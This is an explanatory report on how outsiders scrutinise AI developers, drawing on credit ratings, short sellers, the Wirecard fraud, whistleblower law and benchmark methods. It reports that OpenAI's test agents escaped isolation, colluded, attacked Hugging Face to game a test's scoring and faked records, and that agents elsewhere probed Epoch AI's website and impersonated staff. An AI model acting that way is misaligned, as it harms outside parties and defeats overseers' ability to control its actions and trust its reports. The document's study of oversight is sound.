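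Shopping cannot easily explain this, because S&P and Moody's rated almost every corporate bond that Fitch did. Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition reduced the profits the two older agencies could expect from a good reputation, which weakened their reason to protect it. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, dispute the finding on grade levels. They found no relation between Fitch's market share and the grades after allowing for unobserved differences between industries. Whether Fitch caused grade inflation remains uncertain, but neither study gives much reason to hope that another agency paid by borrowers would make ratings more accurate.

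Egan-Jones, a small rival that charged investors rather than the companies it rated, seems to have done more good. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, compared S&P's grades for each company before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. Across 588 companies, S&P's grades became about three times as responsive to changes in credit risk, according to the CFA Institute's 2014 summary. S&P reacted only when Egan-Jones gave the lower grade, which suggests that S&P feared looking too generous and was not simply copying its rival.

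Egan-Jones had this effect even though it was apparently no more accurate than S&P. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. Investors also have conflicts of interest. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which suits investors who want a high return but whose rules require a good grade. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports that the agency's founder, who was also its main analyst, learned at least three times whether a client was betting for or against a company.

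### The case for letting borrowers pay

Writing for the Progressive Policy Institute, a US think tank, Mandel defends the issuer-pays model. When borrowers pay, everyone can see the grades and criticise them. Most bond buyers want ratings from more than one agency, and they demand higher interest when they suspect a generous grade. The agencies also know that investigators will go through their decisions after the next crisis, so they have a reputation to protect. Even among the mortgage securities and CDOs of 2006, Mandel found that higher-rated ones defaulted less often over the next ten years.

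That last finding shows that the agencies ranked these securities in roughly the right order, but not that the grades meant what investors thought. A pension fund that may buy only AAA bonds needs AAA to mean a particular level of risk, and it gains little from learning that BBB bonds did even worse.

The evidence on multiple ratings is also worse than Mandel suggests. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA tranches of CDOs rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one, although investors had paid extra for the second rating. Each agency tended to adjust its ratings upward when its rival's assumptions were more lenient. Reputation is also a weak safeguard if Mandel is right that nobody can fairly judge agencies on how their ratings perform, because unforeseeable events affect the results.

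Mandel has stronger grounds for doubting that investor-pays would be better, which Qin and Zhou's comparison and Fazeli's both support. The evidence is more favourable to a mixture, in which an agency with different customers can embarrass the agencies that borrowers pay. AI assessors with different customers might similarly embarrass those that developers pay.

### Attempts at reform

In June 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, agreed with the three big agencies that issuers of structured products would pay before an agency did its initial analysis, whatever the result. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes the agency's reason to inflate a grade but not the issuer's reason to shop for a better one, since the issuer can still leave a bad one unpublished. They recommend also making agencies disclose every rating that an issuer requests, though issuers might still sound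 out agencies informally before making a request. Because an agency that has already been paid may do careless work, Bolton and colleagues also want a regulator to check its methods.

A more radical idea was to stop issuers from choosing their raters. In May 2010 the US Senate voted for an amendment by Al Franken under which a board would choose the agency that gave each new structured product its first rating. The final Dodd-Frank Act instead told the SEC to study the matter. A 2012 government report listed seven alternatives to issuer-pays, and an SEC advisory committee was still discussing the question in 2019 and 2020. In 2026 companies were still choosing their raters.

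Mandel objects that assigned agencies would have no reason to do better than average work, and that somebody would have to decide which agencies belonged on the list. Giving more work to the most accurate agencies would help with both problems. But identifying them can take a full cycle of boom and recession, and evidence of a safety grader's accuracy might take even longer to arrive.

### How agencies rate AI's debts

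The agencies are again rating a new kind of debt during a boom. In late 2025 S&P gave an A+ to debt for Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. The borrower was a separate company, 80% owned by the investment firm Blue Owl. According to a column in The Information, S&P's analysts thought the deal itself fairly risky, but Meta had promised to make a payment if it left the project early. The grade was therefore largely a judgment about Meta, and was one notch below Meta's own. Some data centre deals have been rated higher. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* noted a AAA deal backed by a single redeveloped data centre in Illinois, and compared the agencies' position with their position before 2008.

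Rating agencies have less private information about the developers themselves. An S&P managing director told The Information, before OpenAI had sought a public rating, that "we don't see anything that goes on inside of them". Kroll Bond Rating Agency, a smaller firm, gave Anthropic a BB+, one notch below investment grade, in June 2026. The rating stayed private until the Financial Times obtained documents in October. Anthropic had supplied its revenue and adjusted operating income but not its free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, according to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating* (2026). Kroll's analysts estimated the missing numbers and used a risk score instead of a full financial model.

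The grade applied to about $4.4 billion of junior debt in a $35 billion deal to finance chips. Repayment of the junior debt depended on Anthropic's own ability to pay, while the chipmaker Broadcom guaranteed the rest of the debt. Xu (2026) reported in *Anthropic信用评级曝光* that the junior debt paid about 8.5% interest and the guaranteed debt 5.75%.

By September, bankers were pressing the large agencies to give Anthropic and OpenAI investment-grade ratings quickly, as Rao (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs*. Raters have already disagreed about Anthropic. AIR Platforms, a startup that uses AI to rate borrowers, put Anthropic at investment grade and OpenAI below it, according to Forbes Türkiye's *Yapay zeka destekli girişimden OpenAI ve Anthropic’e kredi notu* (2026). AIR's grade for Anthropic is at least a notch above Kroll's, although it came months later.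 Radar Digital reported on 23 November that managers of large bond funds expected Anthropic to get a grade in the BB range. None of the three big agencies had rated it by then.

Investors may trust credit ratings less than they did in 2007. SpaceX, which also builds AI, received investment-grade ratings from all three agencies for a $20 billion bond sale in June 2026. Its bonds then traded at higher interest rates than those ratings implied, as Bao (2026) noted in *OpenAI与Anthropic游说标普争取BBB-评级*.

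None of these grades measures safety. Lenders can lose no more than they lent, so an accident that costs the public ten times a developer's assets is no worse for them than one that only bankrupts the developer. If somebody else guarantees the debt, the developer's conduct may hardly matter to lenders. Caution can even count against a developer, because delaying a model to make it safer also delays the revenue the developer needs to pay its debts.

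### What would play the part of default

Critics can check credit ratings against whether borrowers pay. A contract defines default in advance, default happens on a known date, and the lenders who lost money publicize it. Becker and Milbourn still describe the feedback as slow and imprecise, even in an industry that rates tens of thousands of securities, because defaults are rare and can come years after the grade.

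The obvious equivalent for an AI developer is a serious incident, such as the theft of a model or an escape from a test environment that causes harm. But developers can keep many incidents secret, and raters could argue afterwards about which ones were serious. There are also so few developers that even excellent grades could look wrong by chance. Suppose a rater gives five developers a good grade and five a bad one, and the true yearly risk of a serious incident is 2% for each developer in the first group and 8% for each in the second. After ten years, there is about a 12% chance that the well-graded group will have had at least as many incidents as the other.

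Broken promises are closer in form to defaults on debt. If a developer commits to test every model before using it internally and then skips a test, a rater can date the breach and point to the written commitment it violated. But developers write these promises themselves and can revise them, so a developer that promises little will have a clean record. A rater could account for this by grading the strength of the promises separately from whether the developer kept them, as some AI safety scorecards partly do.

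Repeated outside tests would give faster feedback. A rater could predict that a well-graded developer's safeguards will withstand a week of attack by hired experts in at least nine quarters out of ten. A different organisation could run the test. Testing ten developers every quarter would produce 400 results in a decade, enough to expose a bad rater. But the tests would cover only failures that somebody had thought to look for, and developers would train their models to pass the tests. So before each test, the rater would also need to record which serious incidents it considers likely, with a probability for each, and let others compare that list with the incidents that later become public.

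## Short sellers, reporters and watchdogs: finding what companies hide

Share analysts and rating agencies depend heavily on what companies tell them, so a dishonest company can mislead both for years. The people who uncover hidden misconduct often have other reasons to look. They include reporters, the company's own employees, and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. Reporters and watchdog groups already scrutinize AI developers, and short sellers could join them now that Anthropic's shares trade.

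### How an activist short seller works

A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and later buys the same number to return to the lender. Someone who sells 10,000 borrowed shares at €40 and buys them back at €30 makes €100,000 before fees. If the price rises to €160 instead, they lose €1.2 million, three times what they sold the shares for. An ordinary buyer can lose only the purchase price, but a short seller's losses have no upper limit.

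An activist short seller tries to bring down a company's share price by publishing evidence against it. The work often starts when two records don't match. Leo Perry, a short seller, became suspicious of the German payments company Wirecard after it bought a series of small companies in Asia. In Diplomatisches Magazin's *The Wirecard scandal*, the Financial Times (FT) reporter Dan McCrum recalls that Perry compared Wirecard's descriptions of these companies with public filings and found discrepancies.

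The short seller then gathers documents and interviews people such as former employees and customers. If the evidence supports the case, the short seller sells borrowed shares, publishes a report and buys the shares back once the price has fallen.

A short seller who is right too early can be ruined. Argonaut Capital, a fund that bet against Wirecard, recalled in *Why Wirecard had more red flags than a communist rally* (2020) that it had risked heavy losses before it was proved right. Wirecard's shares fell from €42 to €33 when a critical report came out in February 2016, but three years later, 17 months before the company collapsed, they stood at €167. Anyone who had sold short at €33 and held on would have been down €134 a share.

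### Wirecard: who found what

Wirecard reported that its profits more than quadrupled between 2013 and 2018, and in 2018 it joined the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 leading listed companies. According to *The Wirecard scandal and the role of BaFin* (Jakubeit, 2021), the company had probably made no real profit since at least 2015.

McCrum began writing about Wirecard in 2015, after an Australian hedge fund manager tipped him off. In one early article, he asked why the company had paid about €330 million for Hermes, an Indian business with little revenue. The FT later reported that the seller had bought Hermes six weeks earlier for €37 million. In February 2016 an unknown group called Zatarra published a report of about 100 pages accusing Wirecard of fraud, corruption and hiding income from illegal gambling. It gave the shares a target price of zero. Wirecard called the report "wholly untrue".

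BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, investigated the critics for market manipulation and filed criminal charges. Matthew Earl, one of Zatarra's two authors, said he called BaFin's whistleblower line in January 2017, according to Focus Malaysia's *Germany’s long, lonely campaign*. A separate whistleblower had already warned the panel that checked German companies' accounts, but the panel apparently did not follow up.

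The FT's most important evidence came from inside the company. The mother of a Wirecard lawyer in Singapore contacted McCrum after reading his articles, according to GIJN's *How the Financial Times Exposed a Billion-Dollar Fraud*. Her son then supplied documents about forged and backdated contracts. The FT published the story on 30 January 2019, and the shares fell from €167 to €108 in two days. Police raided Wirecard's Singapore offices the following week.

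German authorities again acted against Wirecard's critics. A Wirecard lawyer told Munich prosecutors that Bloomberg journalists had tried to extort €6 million from the company. The lawyer had no credible witness, but the prosecutors passed the claim to BaFin, apparently without checking it. On 18 February BaFin banned new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months, although Germany's central bank saw no danger to the wider market.

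Wirecard sued the FT and McCrum in March. In April BaFin filed a criminal complaint against two FT journalists and several short sellers. By then Singapore's prosecutors had confirmed that they were investigating Wirecard. The stock exchange's surveillance unit had also reviewed more than half of the trading and found no clear evidence of wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg's *Wirecard Regulator Pursued Critics After a Probe Found Nothing* (2021).

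The FT kept publishing. A leaked spreadsheet suggested that three partner companies had supplied more than 90% of Wirecard's reported profits in 2016 and early 2017. McCrum's colleague Stefania Palma visited one partner's office in Manila and found it shared the space with a tour bus company. More leaked documents in October 2019 led Wirecard's supervisory board to hire the accounting firm KPMG, which could not verify most of the profits reported for 2016 to 2018. EY, Wirecard's regular auditor, only then asked the banks directly whether €1.9 billion of the company's cash existed. The money did not exist, and Wirecard filed for insolvency on 25 June 2020.

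In September 2026 the judges in the criminal case said former chief executive Markus Braun's claim to be a victim was baseless (Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026)). They expect to give their verdict on 14 January 2027 (Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026)).

No single party had the whole case. The short sellers supplied a theory, employees supplied documents, and reporters checked the theory against the documents. Jakubeit blames BaFin's conduct on a bias towards a national champion, and argues that this conduct reassured investors who could have sold in early 2019. Governments that see AI as a contest between countries may be tempted to protect their own developers in the same way.

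### Who exposes fraud, and how much stays hidden

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009; final version 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that, as with Wirecard, exposure depended on many kinds of people. The researchers read about 800 news items per case to find out who had first brought each one to light.

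The companies' own boards or managers revealed 64 of the frauds. Of the other 152, employees exposed 17%, short sellers 15%, analysts 14%, the media 13%, industry regulators 13%, auditors 11% and the SEC 7%, according to Business Ethics' *Who detects corporate fraud?* (2010). Clients, competitors, shareholders and law firms exposed the rest. When Dyck and colleagues weighted the cases by fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24%, probably because exposing a big fraud helps a reporter's career more.

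The figure for short sellers is partly a guess, because they rarely identify themselves. The study credited them when bets against a company rose by an unusual amount in the three months before the news broke. Some of those traders may only have heard what someone else had found.

A study of exposed frauds cannot show how many stay hidden. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated this from the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal. Its former clients, about a fifth of large listed US companies, had to find new auditors and came under general suspicion. If these companies had been no more dishonest than others, any extra fraud that came to light among them shows how much people normally miss:

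share of frauds normally detected ≤ exposure rate at other companies / exposure rate at former Andersen clients

If fraud came to light at 3% of Andersen's former clients and 1% of other companies, for example, people would normally detect at most a third of it, since even intense scrutiny misses some frauds. The paper's estimates of the share detected ranged from 29% to 52%, depending on the measure, with a best estimate of one third. This implies that about 10% of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in an average year. But nearly all the cases ended in settlements, so no court established that those companies had intended to deceive.

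Closer scrutiny seems to have turned up more incidents at AI developers too. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI identified six new incidents two months after the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the evaluator METR has documented 44 cases of AI agents from major developers misbehaving. Nobody knows how many incidents occurred in total, so neither number shows what share was detected.

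### Can a bet against the shares pay for safety research?

Short selling partly solves the funding problem that holds back other independent analysis. A short seller can publish a report for free and recover the cost of months of research by profiting from the trade. But the share price can fall even if the report is wrong, and the short seller can take the profit before anyone checks the report. Short sellers therefore have an incentive to make frightening claims and time their publicity well.

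A 2016 case shows both effects. Muddy Waters, a US short seller, published claims by the security firm MedSec that hackers could attack heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. MedSec was to share in the trading profits and had not warned St. Jude before publication. St. Jude's shares fell about 5% that day, and the company sued for defamation. University of Michigan researchers disputed part of the evidence, but the US Food and Drug Administration later confirmed that some of the devices had security weaknesses.

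St. Jude's weaknesses threatened its sales, but a dangerous practice at an AI developer may barely affect the share price. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion is hiding a fault with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm to the public. Shareholders can lose no more than the company's value, so their expected loss is at most $5 billion, or 1% of that value. The public's expected loss is $10 billion. A share price can easily move 1% in an ordinary day, so a short seller could hardly expect to recover the cost of an expensive investigation by exposing the fault. The effect would be even smaller for Google DeepMind, because investors can bet only against its much larger parent, Alphabet.

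Bad news about a developer's schedule doesn't always lower its share price either. Anthropic's shares rose after it announced the delay to its next model, so anyone who had learned of the delay beforehand and shorted the stock would have lost money.

Short sellers are more likely to expose false statements that matter to investors, such as invented customers, inflated revenue or faked test results. They would investigate safety if a developer told investors about a safeguard that did not exist, or if an incident seemed likely to drive away major customers. Somebody else will usually have to fund investigations of other unsafe conduct.

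### What watchdogs and employees have established about AI developers

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, published *The OpenAI Files* with the Tech Oversight Project in June 2025. The 50-page report's subjects include OpenAI's restructuring, leadership, conflicts of interest and safety compromises. Its main contribution was to gather hundreds of sources, many already public, so readers could compare OpenAI's early promises as a non-profit with what it later did. The publishers were also campaigning against the restructuring. The launch statement, Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), calls the company an "unaccountable Big Tech giant", so readers should rely on the documents more than on the summary.

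Employees can reveal things that no public document contains. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from ever criticising the company or mentioning that the agreements existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, often worth far more than their salaries. After the story appeared, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares and released most former employees from the promise not to criticise it. Piper had obtained the company's documents, so readers did not have to trust an anonymous account. Mills's 2026 report that unreleased models were hard to control drew on many more sources, but outsiders have less to check it against.

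### An outside investigation inside OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach gave outsiders much better evidence. OpenAI had been testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, when some of them escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. It then invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine what the agents had done. (One of the three is married to a man who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, as Curi noted.)

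Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of their investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis. They received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI also had a *redaction right*, a contractual right to remove information from the published report, and used it to withhold some details of how the main model was trained and used.

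They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of these agents joined the attack, which was mainly an attempt to learn how a test's automatic scoring worked so that the agents could fool it. Press accounts had described it as an attempt to steal the test's answers, but the agents could already produce those. At least 7% of the records contained entries that agents had faked. The material was too much for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They warn that it made mistakes and might have misled them.

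The investigation covered seven agreed questions about the agents' behaviour. It did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether it fitted a wider pattern. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents did, but could not judge whether OpenAI had been careless.

Readers had to rely mostly on the company's own report for that. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI admitted it did not know about the attack until a week afterwards. OpenAI also conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, and Axios put those signals in its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions its researchers gave the agents, but it hired outside advisers, including the security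 firm CrowdStrike, to check key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. They could run the models involved and examine the training data. Currently, a developer can decide whether to invite anyone.

### How companies fight back

Even a threat of legal action can stall an investigation. McCrum published a short blog post that linked to the Zatarra report. Wirecard's lawyers argued that the link made the FT responsible for any libel in the report, and the threat held up McCrum's coverage for more than a year. Later, about 30 private detectives searched London for evidence that the FT was working with short sellers. An independent inquiry commissioned by the FT found no collusion.

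A small watchdog has fewer resources to withstand this. In August 2025 a man came to the home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, to serve a subpoena (a legal demand for evidence) from OpenAI (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). According to Landymore in Futurism, Johnston said OpenAI asked him to identify every former employee the group had spoken to and disclose what the group had said to them. Even an unsuccessful demand could frighten off sources.

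OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode, an advocacy group, and its lawyer Nathan Calvin. OpenAI executive Jason Kwon said the subpoenas were part of the company's lawsuit with Elon Musk and aimed to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI #15* that Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. That gave OpenAI some reason to ask about Musk, but it is much harder to see why the case required the names of a watchdog's sources.

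### What the law does for whistleblowers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier AI developers whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But these provisions do not cover an engineer with unrelated duties or an employee who goes to a reporter. They may also leave out smaller dangers, because a risk is catastrophic under the law only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but mainly when they report suspected lawbreaking.

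US federal law protects employees of listed companies, now including Anthropic's, who report suspected fraud on shareholders. The SEC can pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money it collects in a successful case worth more than $1 million. Its rules forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. These laws help when a developer misleads investors about safety, but much less when it takes a risk that is lawful and that it has not misdescribed.

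The European Union's whistleblower directive, which covers breaches of the EU's AI Act from August 2026, goes further in that it can protect people who go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. They must still be reporting a breach of the law, or have reasonable grounds to suspect one.

Legal protection may not persuade many people to speak. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the federal protection introduced in 2002 led more employees to expose fraud. Among whistleblowers who gave their names, 82% said they had been fired, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Financial rewards seem to work better. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where people who report fraud against the government can often claim a share of what it recovers, compared with 14% elsewhere. A summary by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) proposed extending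 such rewards to corporate fraud generally. SB 53 offers no reward, so an employee who reports a danger still risks a lot for little gain.

### A working procedure

McCrum's methods, and his mistakes, suggest how an analyst should handle a tip about an AI developer.

1. Protect the source before accepting documents. Agree on what must stay secret, use encrypted messages, and avoid any device or account that belongs to the developer. McCrum read Wirecard's files on a laptop that could not connect to the internet. Ask how many people have seen each document, because quoting one that only three employees received could identify the source.

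2. Confirm each important fact independently. Two employees who heard the same rumour count as one source. McCrum tested short sellers' claims against company registers and used archived web pages to spot sudden changes at businesses Wirecard was buying. For an AI developer, useful records include old versions of safety policies, technical reports, job advertisements and court filings.

3. Separate what the evidence shows from what it suggests. In early articles McCrum avoided the word "fraud" and called Wirecard's accounts a puzzle. An analyst who can show that a developer skipped a promised test should say so, without guessing at the motive.

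4. Give the developer a fair chance to reply. Send it every serious allegation, with enough detail to answer and a reasonable deadline, but leave out anything that could identify the source. Publish the substance of the answer. If the explanation changes after each new question, as Wirecard's did, keep asking.

5. Have a lawyer read everything before publication, including links and social media posts. One of McCrum's leaked documents carried a "legally privileged" label, which Wirecard could have used to block publication, so he found the same facts in a presentation without the label. The lawyer should also check what the source has signed and whether anyone involved owns or is betting against the developer's shares. If the story describes a security flaw that the developer has not yet fixed, leave out the details an attacker would need.

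## Testing released models from the outside

Anyone with an account can find out what a released model can do by setting it tasks and marking its answers, and can then publish the results. Several organisations now do this soon after each major release, which makes testing the best-developed part of outside analysis. But the results depend heavily on how the tester runs the test, and they cover only the models a developer has chosen to release.

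### From release to published score

The tester first chooses *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A benchmark is most useful when the model passes some tasks and fails others, since a score near 0% or 100% reveals little. Testers can compare their results with others' on a public benchmark, but developers can train on it more easily than on a private one.

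The tester then chooses the settings. Many leading models have an effort level, which controls how long they reason before answering. Higher effort usually raises both the score and the cost. Other settings include the model version, the instructions, the number of attempts and the *scaffold*, the software that lets a model run code, browse the web or use other tools. It is best to write all of these down before the first run, because a tester who keeps changing the settings until the score looks plausible will mostly confirm what they expected.

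During the run, the tester should save every step the model takes, because a model can reach a correct answer by cheating. The tester also needs to contain agents. In October 2026, during an outside evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs, AI agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and impersonated its staff. The agents reached no private data, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

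Then the tester estimates the uncertainty. Suppose the new model answers 140 of 200 questions correctly, or 70%. If the questions are a random sample of those the tester could have asked, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 76%. An older model that scored 66% on a different 200 questions could easily be just as good.

Giving both models the same questions makes the comparison more precise. If they differ on only 20 questions, with only the new model right on 14 and only the old one right on 6, the margin of error on the 4-point difference falls from about 9 points to just over 4, which is still slightly too large to rule out a tie. Repeating the questions averages out randomness in the model's answers, but not the uncertainty that comes from which questions the tester picked. *HiBayES*, a paper by Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI),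 offers a statistical method that handles such sources of uncertainty together.

Finally, the tester compares the model with its rivals and publishes the score, the margin of error, the settings, the cost and any runs left out. Without the settings, nobody else can repeat the test or tell whether a rival's score is comparable.

### Putting different tests on one scale

Epoch AI estimates that most benchmarks stop being useful within one to three years, because the best models start to get nearly everything right. A test that could rank the models of 2023 can't rank today's, and every 2023 model would have scored near zero on most of today's hard tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by estimating how hard each test is from the scores of models that took several tests.

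The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI uses this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>)

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope controls how fast the score rises as ability increases.

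Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 150 and slope 0.1, and a hard one has difficulty 165 and slope 0.2. A model with ability 160 should score 73% on the easy benchmark, where α(C − D) is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and 27% on the hard one, where it is 0.2 × (−5) = −1. If a second model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, its ability must be 165, five points above the first model's, even though it was never tested on the easy one.

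Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes beforehand, so the index estimates them together with the abilities by looking for the values that best explain all the scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The scores covered less than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, but that was enough to link them. Google DeepMind paid for the paper and some of its staff helped write it, but Epoch AI owns the index, which now uses 41 benchmarks.

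The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this kind of reasoning improved by 6 points a year.

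The index takes few resources to produce because it mostly reuses existing scores. Ho and colleagues could fit their version in seconds. But some of those scores come from the developers, who may publish only flattering ones. Epoch AI acknowledges this and adds scores from its own tests and independent leaderboards, which are published whether or not they are good.

A single number also hides what a model is good at, so it can mislead a company choosing a model to write code. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* broke down the score of GPT-6 Astra, which then led the index with 166. Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 despite being two points lower overall.

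*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single scale with four, including one for scientific knowledge and one for acting as an agent. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects more fundamentally that modelling assumptions determine the distance between points on the scale, so a rise from 160 to 170 may not be the same gain in usefulness as a rise from 130 to 140.

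Epoch AI has also compared the index with its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the organisation. None of the models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### What the November 2026 revision changed

The original method searched for the single set of abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the observed scores. Ho and colleagues improvised its error bars by shifting one model's ability until the overall fit got 5% worse and reporting the size of the shift.

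On 4 November 2026 Epoch AI switched the ECI to a Bayesian statistical model, which produces thousands of plausible sets of values instead of one best set. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) lists the benefits as better-justified uncertainty and direct comparison between AI models. An analyst can estimate the probability that one AI model is better than another by counting how often it comes out ahead across the plausible sets. The new method also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others, and it reports a range with a 90% chance of containing each AI model's ability.

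Such ranges often overlap. Epoch AI estimates GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1 (range 158.7 to 164.4) and Claude Opus 5 at 161.6 (range 158.9 to 164.7), which is too close to rank one above the other. Estimates also change as new scores are added. In an Epoch AI table that ends in December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2, but in a later one it was slightly behind.

The revised statistical model cannot handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI treats it as 99.9%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a score of 99% implies an ability 46 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9% implies 69 points. If that were the only test, the arbitrary choice between the two values would change an AI model's estimated ability by more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Other tests reduce this effect, and Epoch AI leaves out models with fewer than four scores between 10% and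 90%. Tim H (2026) raised the problem in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* within two weeks of the revision. Outsiders could find it that quickly because Epoch AI publishes its method and code.

### Averages, time horizons and votes

The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes a simpler approach. For its Intelligence Index, it runs each model on the same set of benchmarks and averages the results. Readers can easily see where a score comes from, but old and new scores stop being comparable when the firm replaces benchmarks that have become too easy. In November 2026 it ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. It also found that Neon matched Fable 5.2 as a coding agent at about half the cost per task.

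Reasoning models generate a lot of text before they answer, and testers pay for all of it. In April 2025, TechCrunch reported that Artificial Analysis had spent $2,767 to run OpenAI's o1 on seven benchmarks. A volunteer could afford that once, but not for every model at every effort level.

METR's *time horizon* uses units that are easier to understand. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve of success against the time people needed, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model may finish them in minutes, and it may do much worse on two-hour tasks outside software. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled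 about every seven months since 2019.

Paying people to do the tasks is the expensive part. METR collected more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, for that paper. At an assumed $100 an hour, that time would cost about $250,000 before any model ran. Longer tasks cost more, and METR has struggled to collect enough of them. In February 2026 it estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours.

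Time horizons and the ECI largely agree, although they use different methods. Ho and colleagues found that a model's ability on their scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon. Both measures show progress speeding up in 2024, by 90% on the ECI and 40% on METR's measure. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. If that still held, the 24 points between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2 would mean a horizon about 28 times as long, but the relationship was fitted to weaker models and may not extend that far.

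Crowd-voted leaderboards measure what people prefer. On the best known, Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, as chess federations do with games:

chance that model A wins = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−(rating of A − rating of B)/400</sup>)

A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them. The method is cheap and hard to saturate because volunteers judge for free and the questions are always new. But voters may reward a confident or flattering answer that is wrong, and few of them check a long piece of code. So although this kind of leaderboard is a good guide to which chatbot people will enjoy using, it is poor evidence of which model could find a flaw in a bank's software.

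### Testing how models behave

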